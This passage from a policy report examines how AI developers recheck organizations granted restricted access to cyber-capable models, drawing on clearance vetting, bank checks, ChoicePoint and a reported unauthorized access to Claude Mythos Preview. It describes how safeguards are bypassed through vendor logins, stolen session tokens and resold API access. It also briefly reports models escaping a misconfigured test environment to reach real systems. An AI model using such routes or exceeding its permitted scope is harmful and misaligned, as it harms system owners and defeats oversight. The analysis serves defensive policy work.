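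A user who turns off the setting or removes the last qualifying key can lose approval. To regain it, the user has to repeat the identity check and go through another review, even after restoring the setting. OpenAI warns that this review may not succeed. Members of a small-business workspace who hold an individual approval have to meet the same rules.

OpenAI has also repeated checks because of its own mistake. After finding a technical problem in its verification process, it removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again under the current requirements. Tracing which approvals depended on a faulty check and rerunning it is a valuable safeguard that developers could also use for organizations.

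Organizations follow a separate process, and Advanced Account Security is not available on accounts that a company manages. The single sign-on that OpenAI requires for Daybreak Red should lock out an employee who leaves, provided the company closes that person's login. Individuals using Blue face an automatic check on a physical key, but the published rules contain no equivalent for every employee using Red, the far more permissive tier.

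### What the later checks leave out

The table maps these controls to the three questions covered by the word "vetted". Most address fitness or use, and few address who the organization is.

| Control after approval | Who the organization is | Whether it is fit for access | Whether it uses access as agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's key and seat conditions | No | Partly: settings in the Claude account | No |
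| OpenAI's address list | No, but shows where a request comes from | Partly: one network control | No |
| Stored records and automated flags | Only by chance, if behavior points to an impostor | Sometimes, if a login looks stolen | Yes, except for the target's permission |
| OpenAI's reporting duties | Yes, if the partner reports | Partly, if the partner reports | Yes, if the partner notices and reports |
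| OpenAI's hardware-key rule | Individuals only | Individuals only | No |
| New approval for a higher tier or model | Yes, if reviewers ask again | Yes, if reviewers ask again | Possibly, from past records |

Several facts that supported the original approval drop out of sight unless the partner reports a change or asks for something new:

- the company still exists, and the same people own and direct it;
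- its SOC 2 report or ISO certificate has not lapsed;
- the certified testers still work there;
- it still runs background checks, manages its devices and limits outbound traffic;
- its work still needs the relaxed safeguards;
- someone with authority still approves each test.

Changes in these facts accumulate undetected, like faults in a shutdown system that no test finds. A partner approved in October 2026 could lose its certificate in January and its testers in March without triggering any of the published software conditions.

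A developer could recheck part of this list with little effort. Business registries and some certification directories are public, so software could use the names and links from the application to query them every month and alert a reviewer when a company dissolves or a certificate disappears. Ownership is harder to recheck because many registries don't record it reliably, and for background checks the developer would need either an auditor's report or the partner's word. Asking each partner to confirm its answers once a year would take an administrator a few minutes and would at least make someone there reread them.

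## What repeated review has found in other fields

Governments and banks have rechecked people and customers for much longer than AI developers have, and some of their results are public. These records are fairly good evidence of how soon reviewers learn about a problem and how much work rechecking creates. They are much weaker evidence of how much harm it prevents, because the programs were not set up as experiments and have no matched group that went unreviewed.

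### From reinvestigations to continuous vetting

A US security clearance lets a person see classified information. An applicant fills in a questionnaire, and investigators check the answers. The government used to reinvestigate each holder, normally every ten years for a Secret clearance and every five for Top Secret, according to the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. Jones reports in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* that by 2017 a backlog had stretched the Top Secret interval to six years.

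Continuous vetting uses software to monitor clearance holders instead of reviewing them on a schedule. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs background investigations for most federal agencies, receives data from criminal, terrorism and financial databases and from public records. When new information about a clearance holder appears, the system raises an alert. According to DCSA's *NBIS CV One Sheet* (2022), staff first assess whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing. If it is, investigators gather the facts, and adjudicators then uphold, suspend or revoke the clearance.

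By October 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders in continuous vetting, along with other staff, for a total of about 3.6 million people. Scheduled reinvestigations dwindled, from 7,716 across agencies in the first three months of 2025 to 73 between April and June of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees government-wide personnel vetting reform, reports that DCSA retired them at the end of June with a few exceptions. Officials still use a full reinvestigation to resolve serious issues. The Department of Energy, for example, starts one only when it cannot otherwise resolve an alert or something the holder has reported.

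Under a policy that DCSA (2026) announced in May, contractors' cleared staff must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years. The questionnaire is useful because software can only find what someone else has recorded. A drunk-driving arrest triggers an alert because it leaves a police record. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Security Clearance* (2022) points out that foreign-born relatives and overseas connections do not trigger alerts, although the first questionnaire asks about them. Many important changes at an AI partner, such as a new investor or the departure of its best testers, probably leave as little trace.

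All this evidence is about vetting individuals. A person has one criminal record and normally one credit history to check, but no database tracks whether a company still runs background checks. An AI developer could adopt continuous vetting for organizations, but it would have far fewer records to search.

### How much earlier problems surface

In slides for contractors, DCSA (2021) reported that continuous vetting found problems 7 years and 1 month before the next reinvestigation was due for Secret clearances, and 2 years and 7 months before it was due for Top Secret clearances. These figures are presumably averages, and it is unclear from the slides which clearance holders they cover.

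If problems arise evenly over a five-year cycle, the average wait for the next review is two and a half years, which is close to the Top Secret figure. With a ten-year cycle, the same reasoning gives about five years for the Secret figure, so the reported seven is surprisingly long. Perhaps many of the alerts concerned young recruits whose first investigation was recent. Either way, most of the gain comes from checking often, and a daily search should find problems sooner than a review every ten years.

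The comparison assumes that nobody would have told the government sooner, but often somebody had. Of 44,000 valid alerts in the slides, 19,000, or 43%, contained information that officials did not already have. For the remaining 57%, the holder or a third party had presumably reported the matter first. That is the closest thing to a real figure for the model above, which assumed that AI partners would report 60% of changes. AI partners would probably report a smaller share, because clearance holders have a formal duty to report and know that the government searches the databases anyway, and because the 57% leaves out everything that neither a person reported nor a database recorded.

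In 2021, William Lietzau, then DCSA's director, told reporters about an alert that identified a clearance holder's fugitive warrant for attempted murder and felonious assault, five and a half years before the holder's next reinvestigation was due, according to Air Force Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021). Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* adds that the incident had happened only the day before, and that DCSA's coordination with the police led to an arrest. The software did not discover the crime, since the police already had a warrant, but it allowed the department to learn of the warrant within a day.

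This is good evidence of early warning. It doesn't show whether early warning has prevented leaks or spying, because none of these official reports compares the number of such cases before and after the change. When GAO surveyed federal agencies, they named access to real-time information, which they could see directly, as the main benefit of the reform. The Performance Accountability Council rates progress on managing risk as "Poor" because the planned improvements to continuous vetting are late. By June 2026 agencies had enrolled 78% of the workforce they intend to cover.

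### Counting the alerts

The number of alerts has grown much faster than the number of people enrolled. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO testimony to Congress, reports that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 by the spring of 2025. Published counts vary widely because agencies count different things.

| Period | What the agency counted | Number |
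|---|---|---|
| Up to October 2021 | Valid alerts at DCSA, as DCSA reported them | 44,000, of which 19,000 were new information |
| One quarter in fiscal year 2023 | Alerts requiring review, from Czyz | About 30,000 |
| April–June 2025 | Alerts requiring review, from Czyz | More than 100,000 |
| January–March 2026 | Alerts with new information, as Jones read them off an official chart | About 53,000 |
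| Latest quarter reported in September 2026 | All alerts handled by the Department of Homeland Security | More than 500,000 |

Jones found no official explanation for the fall, which came in the last three months of 2025. The Homeland Security figure comes from Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*. A single department is very unlikely to have ten times as many serious alerts as DCSA, so the figure probably includes every hit, even trivial ones.

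Homeland Security also rates its alerts by risk, which is the best available indication of how many matter. It rated 92% low-risk, 6% medium and 2% high. A low-risk alert may still be accurate, since the arrest or unpaid debt may be real but minor. Still, staff had to get through about 460,000 low-risk alerts to reach 10,000 high-risk ones. They took 13 days on average to review an alert. If high-risk alerts took at least that long, the reviews would be too slow for an AI program in which misuse takes a week.

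There is no clean count of how many alerts lead to a lost clearance. DCSA's 2021 chart of denials and revocations puts alerts in the same category as incident reports, which often come from employers. Minutes from NISPPAC (2026), the committee through which contractors advise the government on security rules, record an official's estimate that 98% of all applications and reinvestigations end in the holder's favor, so most alerts probably change nothing. Jones reported about one new actionable alert for every 100 people enrolled in the last three months of 2025, which is a rate of between four and five per 100 people a year. That is close to the 5% a year assumed for AI partners in the model, but an alert is only a reason to investigate, and the share of people who become unfit must be well below the alert rate.

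Officials make mistakes even after human review. Before the government can take away a contractor employee's clearance, it has to set out its case in a statement of reasons. Over one year, lawyers at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals reviewed 1,024 of these statements and rejected 90, nearly 9%, because they were factually or legally inaccurate. Investigators and adjudicators had already judged all of these cases serious enough to pursue. An AI developer that suspends partners based on flagged conversations, without outside review, has little reason to expect fewer errors.

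Resolving alerts also competes with other work. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that DCSA's number of pending investigations to resolve alerts tripled in a single quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. The council blames this influx for part of the growing backlog of background investigations, so rechecking existing clearance holders may now be delaying new ones. LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the defense contractor MANTECH, told the advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programs. DCSA replied that it was collecting more information, and that it sometimes struggles to reach the people its alerts concern.

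These official numbers may be unreliable. ClearanceJobs reports that GAO examined data from seven agencies that account for more than 90% of the cleared population and found much of it incomplete, inaccurate or both. The review covered eight categories, including continuous vetting.

### Reviews of whole companies

DCSA also inspects contractors that the government has already approved to handle classified information, which is closer to what an AI developer would have to do. It carried out more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025 and documented 815 violations (Collins, 2026, *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*). In September 2025, contractors still had 1,032 recorded vulnerabilities to fix.

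Nearly 60% of the violations were data spills, in which classified information ended up on an unclassified system. Another 11.5% involved storing classified information improperly. Most of these were presumably accidents, and many would not make a company unfit to hold secrets. But there were 815 violations in 4,600 reviews, about 18 per 100, so lapses at approved organizations look common even when the organizations know inspectors are coming. Some contractors may have reported their own violations, in which case the reviews discovered fewer than 815.

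Coverage is also incomplete. Czyz reports that over 13,000 organizations have staff who go through the government's vetting system. If DCSA reviewed no company twice, it reached about a third of them in the year. DCSA set up a center in 2019 to lighten the load, but participants in GAO's focus groups complained that it was short of staff and did little to reduce risk. Homeland Security can run half a million record checks on people in a quarter, but reviewing a company requires someone to visit or question it.

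### Banks and the ownership of their customers

Banks have to know their customers, including companies, for much the same reason that company-formation agents do. Under US rules, a bank has to understand what a customer does and who its beneficial owners are, meaning the people who ultimately own or control it. It also has to keep this information current, with more effort for riskier customers.

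Banks repeat their customer checks in two ways. In a calendar review, staff reopen the file on a set date, perhaps every year for a currency exchange and every few years for a bakery. In an event-driven review, they reopen it early because of something like a new director, a news story or a payment that doesn't fit the business. Staff doing calendar reviews spend most of their time on customers that haven't changed. Event-driven reviews are cheaper, but they only happen if the bank hears about the event.

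Until this year, American banks also had to identify and verify a company's owners every time it opened a new account. A company that opened five accounts in a year went through the check five times, while one that kept a single account for a decade might never face it again. On February 13, 2026 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN, lifted that requirement. As the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains, banks may now limit the ownership check to three occasions:

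- when the customer opens its first account;
- when the bank knows of facts that reasonably call the earlier information into question;
- when the bank's own risk-based procedures require it.

The relief is optional, so a bank may keep checking at every new account. It must still monitor accounts for suspicious activity and follow its own procedures, according to America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Streamlines Customer Due Diligence Requirements*. The SBA Office of Advocacy reports that FinCEN considers the change unlikely to undermine the system. That is a regulator's judgment, and a count of how often repeated checks found a new owner would be stronger evidence.

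The change is sensible as far as it goes, because opening a savings account is almost no evidence of whether a company has been sold. AI developers' practice of reviewing a partner again when it asks for a higher tier or a newer model is easier to defend, since a higher tier raises the damage that an unsuitable partner could do. But such a request is no better than a new bank account as a sign that ownership has changed.

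### Why most alarms are false

Banks also use software to monitor their customers' payments and investigate what it flags. Most of these alerts are false, mostly because few customers launder money. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, 100 of whom launder money, and its software flags 90% of the launderers and 2% of the honest customers. The bank will investigate 90 launderers and 1,998 honest customers, so about 96% of its alerts will be false. If it halves the error rate for honest customers, about 92% will still be false.

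An AI access program should do better, because it has fewer customers and probably a higher share of bad ones. With 200 partners, 2 of them unsuitable, the same software would flag both of those and about 4 honest ones. A developer could phone all six in a morning. But developers' systems flag individual conversations, and a partner's red team may write exploits all day, which would look alarming from anyone else. The number of false alarms depends on how well the software can tell approved exploit work from unapproved work, and the developers have not published figures on this.

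Each alert costs a bank about the same whether the customer is large or small, but a small account earns it very little. Banks have therefore sometimes closed the accounts of whole classes of customers, such as money-transfer firms and charities that work in war zones, instead of examining them one by one. This practice, known as de-risking, cuts off honest customers along with dishonest ones and pushes some of the money into channels that nobody monitors. It also makes a bank's record look better, because customers it has dropped cannot set off alerts.

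AI developers have the same incentive. The eight-person testing firm described earlier would pay little for its access, and its work for clients would probably trigger more flags than a bank's internal security team would. A developer under pressure to cut review costs could raise its entry conditions until firms of that size no longer qualified, without deciding they were dangerous.

### ChoicePoint

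ChoicePoint, a data broker near Atlanta, sold personal information, including Social Security numbers and credit histories, to more than 50,000 businesses. Like an AI developer with a restricted model, it vetted its customers and then let them use a powerful product from their own offices. It told the public that every customer had to complete "a rigorous credentialing process" and that it monitored how they used its records.

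In 2005 ChoicePoint acknowledged that the personal financial records of more than 163,000 people had been compromised. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, the company had approved customers who lied about their credentials and gave commercial mail drops as business addresses. Some applicants had used fax machines in public shops to apply on behalf of several supposedly separate companies. According to the FTC's complaint, as quoted by TeachPrivacy, ChoicePoint also approved some applicants without further inquiry even though its internal reports linked them to possible fraud with another person's Social Security number.

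The first check was poor, but ChoicePoint had later chances to notice the fraud. Police and prosecutors sent it subpoenas that pointed to fraudulent activity going back to 2001, and the FTC alleged that it neither tightened its approvals nor monitored its customers afterwards. A subpoena about a customer is as clear a reason to review that customer again as a company is likely to get, but it helps only if the company then does the review. The fraud led to at least 800 cases of identity theft.

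ChoicePoint settled in January 2006 without admitting a violation. It paid a $10 million civil penalty, then the largest in the FTC's history, and $5 million to compensate consumers. The order also changed how it vetted customers, and each of the three questions about a vetted organization has a counterpart in it:

- ChoicePoint had to verify the identity of businesses that applied for consumer reports.
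- It had to visit certain applicants' premises, to see whether they were the businesses they said they were.
- It had to audit what customers did with the reports. The FTC's chair explained that this meant making sure they used the information as they had attested in their applications, according to Computerwoche's *US government fines ChoicePoint $10M for data breach*.

An outside auditor had to examine ChoicePoint's security program every two years until 2026. The company said separately that it was vetting "broad categories of customer accounts" again. A developer would have to do the same if it found that an early version of its application process had been too lax.

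The case is good evidence that a business can pass a check, misuse its access for years and leave warning signs that nobody follows up. It can't show how well the remedies worked, since nobody knows how many fraudsters would have applied without them, but a later lapse is not encouraging. According to the FTC, ChoicePoint turned off a security tool that monitored access to one of its databases in April 2008 and didn't notice for four months. During that time an unknown person ran unauthorized searches for 30 days and exposed the data of 13,750 people.

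The FTC charged that this violated the 2006 order. ChoicePoint paid $275,000 and agreed to send the agency a detailed report on its protections every two months for two years. The FTC also alleged that a working tool would probably have caught the searches much earlier. AI developers now depend on similar monitoring, and for some customers it will run on storage the customer controls. A developer could test it with little effort by having its staff send a few obviously suspicious requests through an approved account every week and checking that a flag arrives.

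## Breaches and access that reaches outsiders

ChoicePoint's fraudsters had to fill in an application, so a better reviewer could have stopped them. Outsiders who take over an approved account, or get in through a company that works for the developer, are never reviewed. In April 2026 a small group reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, through a company working for the developer.

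### The Claude Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic announced the model and Project Glasswing on April 7. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documentation its reporters had seen and on one person who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal.

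Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning systems in which an outside company does work for the developer. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic uses a small number of vendors to help develop its models. At that point the company had found no breach beyond the vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems.

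Other outlets repeated Bloomberg's story and added details. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, writes that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly combined that person's access with information from an earlier breach at Mercor, a data company, to guess where the model was. The Next Web reports only that a contractor's employee appeared to have played some part. Tom's Hardware reports that the worker gave colleagues access to the model, which is hard to reconcile with a group that met in an online forum. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* reports that outsiders also used shared accounts and API keys belonging to vendors with access for penetration testing. According to Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim*, the activity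 seemed to come from an external development platform, not from the service that Anthropic's customers use.

| Question | What Anthropic said in April | What news outlets reported |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders get in? | It was investigating a report that they had | Yes, a small group |
| When? | Not confirmed | From April 7, the day of the announcement |
| Through whom? | A vendor's environment | A contractor's employee, possibly with shared vendor accounts |
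| How did they find the model? | Not confirmed | Partly from information stolen from Mercor |
| What did they do with it? | Not confirmed | Used it regularly, but not for security work |
| Did they reach anything else? | It had no evidence that they did | Possibly other unreleased models |

The central claim is probably true, since Bloomberg had seen documents and Anthropic pointed to a particular kind of environment instead of denying the report. The details of who did it and how are much less well supported, because most seem to come from the same anonymous source.

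It is also unclear how the incident ended. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, wrote on April 23 that the group still had access. VKTR, a trade site, later noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut them off, or whether anyone had used the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a long account of its security work published at the end of August, does not mention the incident.

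If the reports are right, the group had access to the model for at least two weeks, about the median time that intruders went unnoticed in Mandiant's cases. Its reported restraint would have made it harder to catch, because software that looks for harmful requests doesn't flag ordinary work. To notice the group, Anthropic would have had to look at who was using the model, for example by flagging a login from an unfamiliar place or one account in use on several computers at once. Anthropic did not begin keeping 30 days of records for all use of its most capable models until June.

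### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). In March 2026 attackers put malware into some versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that many companies, including Mercor, use in their software. Mercor confirmed in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intrusion took place from March 24 to 30 and that the intruder downloaded data.

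The notice went to Mercor's experts and covers only their personal information. AI developers worried that the breach might also have exposed how they train their models. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported on April 4 that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating.

Anthropic launched Mythos Preview three days after that report, so it already knew about the breach that reportedly helped the group find the model. The breach was a good reason for Anthropic to review what the stolen material revealed about its own systems and how much of that was still accurate. A developer can change the systems that stolen information describes, even though it can't get the information back.

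A stronger defense is to ensure that knowing where a model is doesn't help anyone who lacks permission to use it. If a contractor's login gave access to a model the contractor had no reason to use, the login had too many permissions, and Mercor's role was secondary. Anthropic has not confirmed that this happened.

### Outside the reach of the partner check

None of the reports traces the access to a Glasswing partner. Even if Anthropic had vetted every partner perfectly on April 7 (a higher s in the model above) and again every morning (a shorter T), the contractor's employee would still have had a login. The weak point was a supplier and its credentials, and the program did not examine that supplier.

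David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model, which is a guess. The leak seems to have come from elsewhere, but he is right that the risk grows with the number of users. If 3,000 people can use a restricted model, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of sharing a login or having one stolen, the chance of at least one such incident in a year is about 26%. With 300 people it is about 3%. Limits on users, such as Anthropic's later cap of 75 in Red Team Access, therefore reduce the risk more than they might seem to, provided the developer also counts its own staff and vendors.

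Anthropic has tightened its security since, though it attributes the changes to more capable models and its own growing use of AI agents. In early April it began a company-wide effort that cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data. It also made internal services verify each other's identity and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Reducing standing access would also help prevent a contractor's login from granting too much access.

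In August the company asked every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Tests run by default in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model itself.
- API keys stay outside that environment.
- The tester verifies the configuration before every evaluation.
- A monitor watches each run, alerts a person if the model goes beyond its permitted scope, and ends the exercise.

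A different problem prompted these rules. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had reached the internet from a third party's misconfigured test environment and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Most of the practices therefore aim to contain a model, and only a few, such as the rule on API keys, would also help block outsiders. Anthropic admitted that its earlier security work had missed "third-party evaluations above all" and said it was preparing companion practices for partners with Mythos 5. The August post sets no equivalent rules for vendors that help build its models, the kind of vendor CBS News described in April.

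### Resold access

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Its officials wrote that attackers were combining automated hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). These resellers collect accounts with AI developers, some stolen or opened under false names, and sell access to people who cannot or do not want to sign up themselves.

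The rise in AI-driven attacks has so far had little to do with privileged access, and the quoted passages mention no restricted model. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the weaknesses the attackers exploited were not new, and that the NCSC saw no new capability in the tools. Many attackers get by with models that anyone can download. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which an AI agent, given only rudimentary instructions, found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Someone who can break into badly maintained systems with so little effort does not need to get past a vetting program.

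Resellers also seem to trade mostly in ordinary models. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* describes one service that offers several Claude Opus and Sonnet models and OpenAI's Codex, all then on general sale. Okta, which makes login software, says buyers want discounts of 70% to 90%, access from countries where the developers do not sell, and some anonymity. Even an advertisement for a restricted model would be weak evidence that the seller had access to it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found that some sellers quietly substitute a different model for the one the customer chose.

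The methods used in the underground trade in AI access matter more here than the products sold, because a thief could use the same methods on an approved account. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports that sellers openly advertise stolen session tokens, with software that checks whether each one still works. A session token keeps a user signed in after they have supplied their password and hardware key, so a thief who copies one may need neither. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes platforms that supply phone numbers to pass sign-up checks and brokers who create fake credentials. Such a broker could also help someone apply for one of the lighter access tiers.

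Approved accounts would not suit a reseller, who makes money by putting many customers through each account. Traffic from dozens of strangers soon stops looking like one tester's work, and a strict limit on users makes them hard to hide. A private buyer is more worrying, because OpenAI's restricted model completes so many more hacking requests than its general one that a criminal group might pay well for a single stolen login and use it sparingly. That sale would probably never appear on a public forum.

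### Events that should reopen an approval

OpenAI's intake contract requires partners to report unauthorized access to their approved credentials, which covers the most obvious event. The Mythos and Mercor cases suggest a longer list of re-review triggers:

- Someone outside the approved team used an approved account, or may have.
- An intruder got into the computers, login system or cloud storage that approved users depend on, even if nothing points to the model account.
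- A supplier that controls any of those systems had a breach.
- Someone stole work that the model had produced, such as exploits or a list of unrepaired flaws.
- A breach anywhere revealed how the partner or the developer runs its restricted access.

Replacing a partner's credentials after a breach doesn't stop a thief who already has the partner's exploits, because using them doesn't require an account. The partner also has to warn the companies whose products the exploits target. An employee can leak this kind of material by accident too. ITPro points out that a reseller running a relay service can see every prompt, so a tester who buys discounted access from one for side work may reveal a client's security weaknesses to the reseller.

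A developer could keep up with reports of every serious breach at its partners. At Cyentia's rate of just over 9% a year, 200 typical organizations would have about 18 significant incidents a year, or one every three weeks. Large companies have more incidents, but the number would probably still be manageable.

If each partner has ten suppliers with the same rate of incidents, suppliers would add about 180 incidents a year, and 61% of partners would have at least one affected supplier. No developer will run that many reviews. A developer could instead review only incidents at suppliers that can sign in as an approved user or control an approved user's computer. With two such suppliers per partner, there would be about 36 supplier incidents a year. But many partners use the same suppliers, so the incidents would come in clusters, as when the malware in LiteLLM reached many companies in the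 same week.

The partner has to do most of the reporting, including for breaches at its suppliers, because a company that manages a partner's laptops has no contract with the AI developer. The partner's contract with that company needs a clause requiring prompt notice of a breach. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards gives the partner more responsibility for reporting, because nobody at Anthropic reads the flags the system raises, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A partner's staff could confirm that an intruder had used the model while Anthropic knew nothing about it.

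In April, the partners probably had nothing to report, because the vendor was Anthropic's. A developer should require its own vendors to report the same events and should tell its partners when one happens on its side.

### What to recheck first

Parts of a re-review can happen on the day of the report, but others can't begin until an investigation is over. The times in the table are rough estimates.

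| What to recheck | What the developer and partner do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | End every open session, replace keys and tokens, register hardware keys again | Hours |
| Users | Compare the account list with the approved team, and call anyone added since the intrusion began | A day |
| Logs of use | Stop automatic deletion, then ask each user to confirm their own sessions | Days |
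| Output | Read what the model wrote in sessions that nobody recognizes | Days |
| Controls | Find out how the intruder got in, then test the repair | Weeks to months |
| Responsible team | Confirm who now runs the work, who approves tests and whether the original answers were true | Weeks |

The developer should first stop deleting records, which takes one instruction. If it keeps records for 30 days, each day of delay erases the oldest remaining day, which may be when the intruder arrived. An intruder who controls a customer's cloud account may also be able to alter or delete the records the customer holds, so the developer should ask for a copy immediately or require in advance that the customer's storage block deletions.

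Changing passwords is not enough if an intruder has stolen a session token, because the token can keep working until someone ends the session. If the intruder controls the login system, they will also get any new credentials, so the partner has to repair that system first.

Shared accounts make the log check nearly useless, because the log records when a login was active but not who was using it. Hackread's claim that vendor accounts were shared is unconfirmed, but if it is true, Anthropic may have had trouble working out which sessions belonged to outsiders.

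Suppose the company that manages laptops for the hypothetical eight-person testing firm calls on a Monday morning to say that someone has stolen a technician's login. The firm phones Anthropic, which suspends the firm's access, ends all its sessions and preserves its records. By evening the five testers have reviewed the past 30 days of sessions and found three at night that none of them recognizes. In one, the model wrote a working exploit for a file-transfer product. On Tuesday the firm and Anthropic warn the product's maker. By then they have limited most of the damage, but they still don't know how the thief got the login or whether the laptop company has other intruders.

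Investigating a breach can take months. Mercor emailed its experts about the breach in early April and finished its investigation by June 25, 87 days after the intrusion ended. It called identifying the affected personal information "time-consuming". New audit evidence, such as a new Type II report, also takes months. For most of that period, the developer has to rely on the investigators' findings and the answers to its own questions.

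After a breach, reviewers should ask whether the partner's attestations were true, as well as how the intruder got in. A control can exist and still fail, as when a thief tricks a careful employee. But if the partner attested to phishing-resistant logins and the intruder signed in with only a password, the attestation was false for at least part of the company, and the reviewer has reason to doubt the partner's other attestations.

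### How defense contractors report breaches

Defense contractors work under a stricter standard. The US Defense Department puts a clause on cyber incidents into contracts that involve certain sensitive but unclassified information. When a contractor discovers an incident affecting a system that holds this information, it must:

- report the incident within 72 hours;
- look for evidence of what the intruder reached, including specific computers, data and user accounts;
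- keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days after the report;
- give the department access for its own forensic analysis if asked;
- put the same clause into subcontracts that involve the information.

OpenAI's August contract requires partners to give immediate notice, but only of an intruder who may have reached the approved credentials, whereas a contractor has to report any intruder in the relevant system. Anthropic's public guide contains no reporting duty.

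The two approaches also treat suppliers differently. OpenAI makes the customer responsible for everything anyone does with its credentials. This gives the customer a strong reason to choose suppliers carefully, but the supplier has no duty to tell anyone about a breach. The defense clause, by contrast, applies directly to the supplier.

A 72-hour reporting deadline is too long for a tier that allows exploit development, because a thief can have a working exploit on the first day. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers essential services such as energy and transport, splits the report into stages. As adopted in 2022, it requires an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. An AI developer could ask partners to phone the same day with only the name of the affected system and send the rest later. Partners would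 be more willing to call early if they did not first have to understand what had happened.

Reporting rules work only if someone willing to report a breach notices it. In the Mythos case, the employee who reportedly helped the group had a valid login and no wish to report the breach. The contractor would have had to notice that its employee was sharing access, and Anthropic would have had to notice who was using its model.

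## Acquisitions and changes of ownership

The day after a sale, a partner has the same name, registration number, staff, laptops and logins, so software that checks account settings has nothing to flag. But the new owner can replace the directors, change what the approved team works on and read what it has produced. The reviewer judged the old owner's need for the model and willingness to keep promises. The buyer may want the access for something else, have a worse record or answer to a different government, and any of these could immediately make the approval wrong.

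A buyer also lawfully acquires the organization's accounts, stored exploits and lists of unrepaired flaws, which an intruder would have to steal. The logs will show nothing unusual, because nobody has broken in.

### OpenAI, Cursor and SpaceX

The best-documented case of a developer reconsidering a customer after the customer was sold is Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years through ordinary commercial access, with the standard safeguards on its models.

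OpenAI had plenty of warning that a competitor might buy Cursor. In April 2026, SpaceX announced that it had the right to buy Cursor later that year for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). SpaceX had recently merged with xAI, which makes the Grok models and competes with OpenAI. SpaceX agreed to the purchase in June and completed it on August 14.

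Two weeks later, on August 28, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end the contract and proposed a shutoff date of November 12. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. As evidence, it said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI.

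OpenAI's agreement with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI chose to end the agreement on November 12, the latest date it could, and described this as the maximum notice under the contract. That date is exactly 90 days after the sale closed, so the window was probably 90 days. OpenAI gave notice 14 days after the sale closed, which left Cursor 76 days. It also refused to supply future models during that time, including Astra, which was about to be released.

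Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, replied that OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic and that the companies were talking. He added that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Musk responded, "I couldn't care less", Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

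Anthropic made the opposite choice within hours. Its co-founder Tom Brown called Cursor a trusted partner and promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to Digital Trends' *Stung by OpenAI pulling GPT models from Cursor?* (2026).

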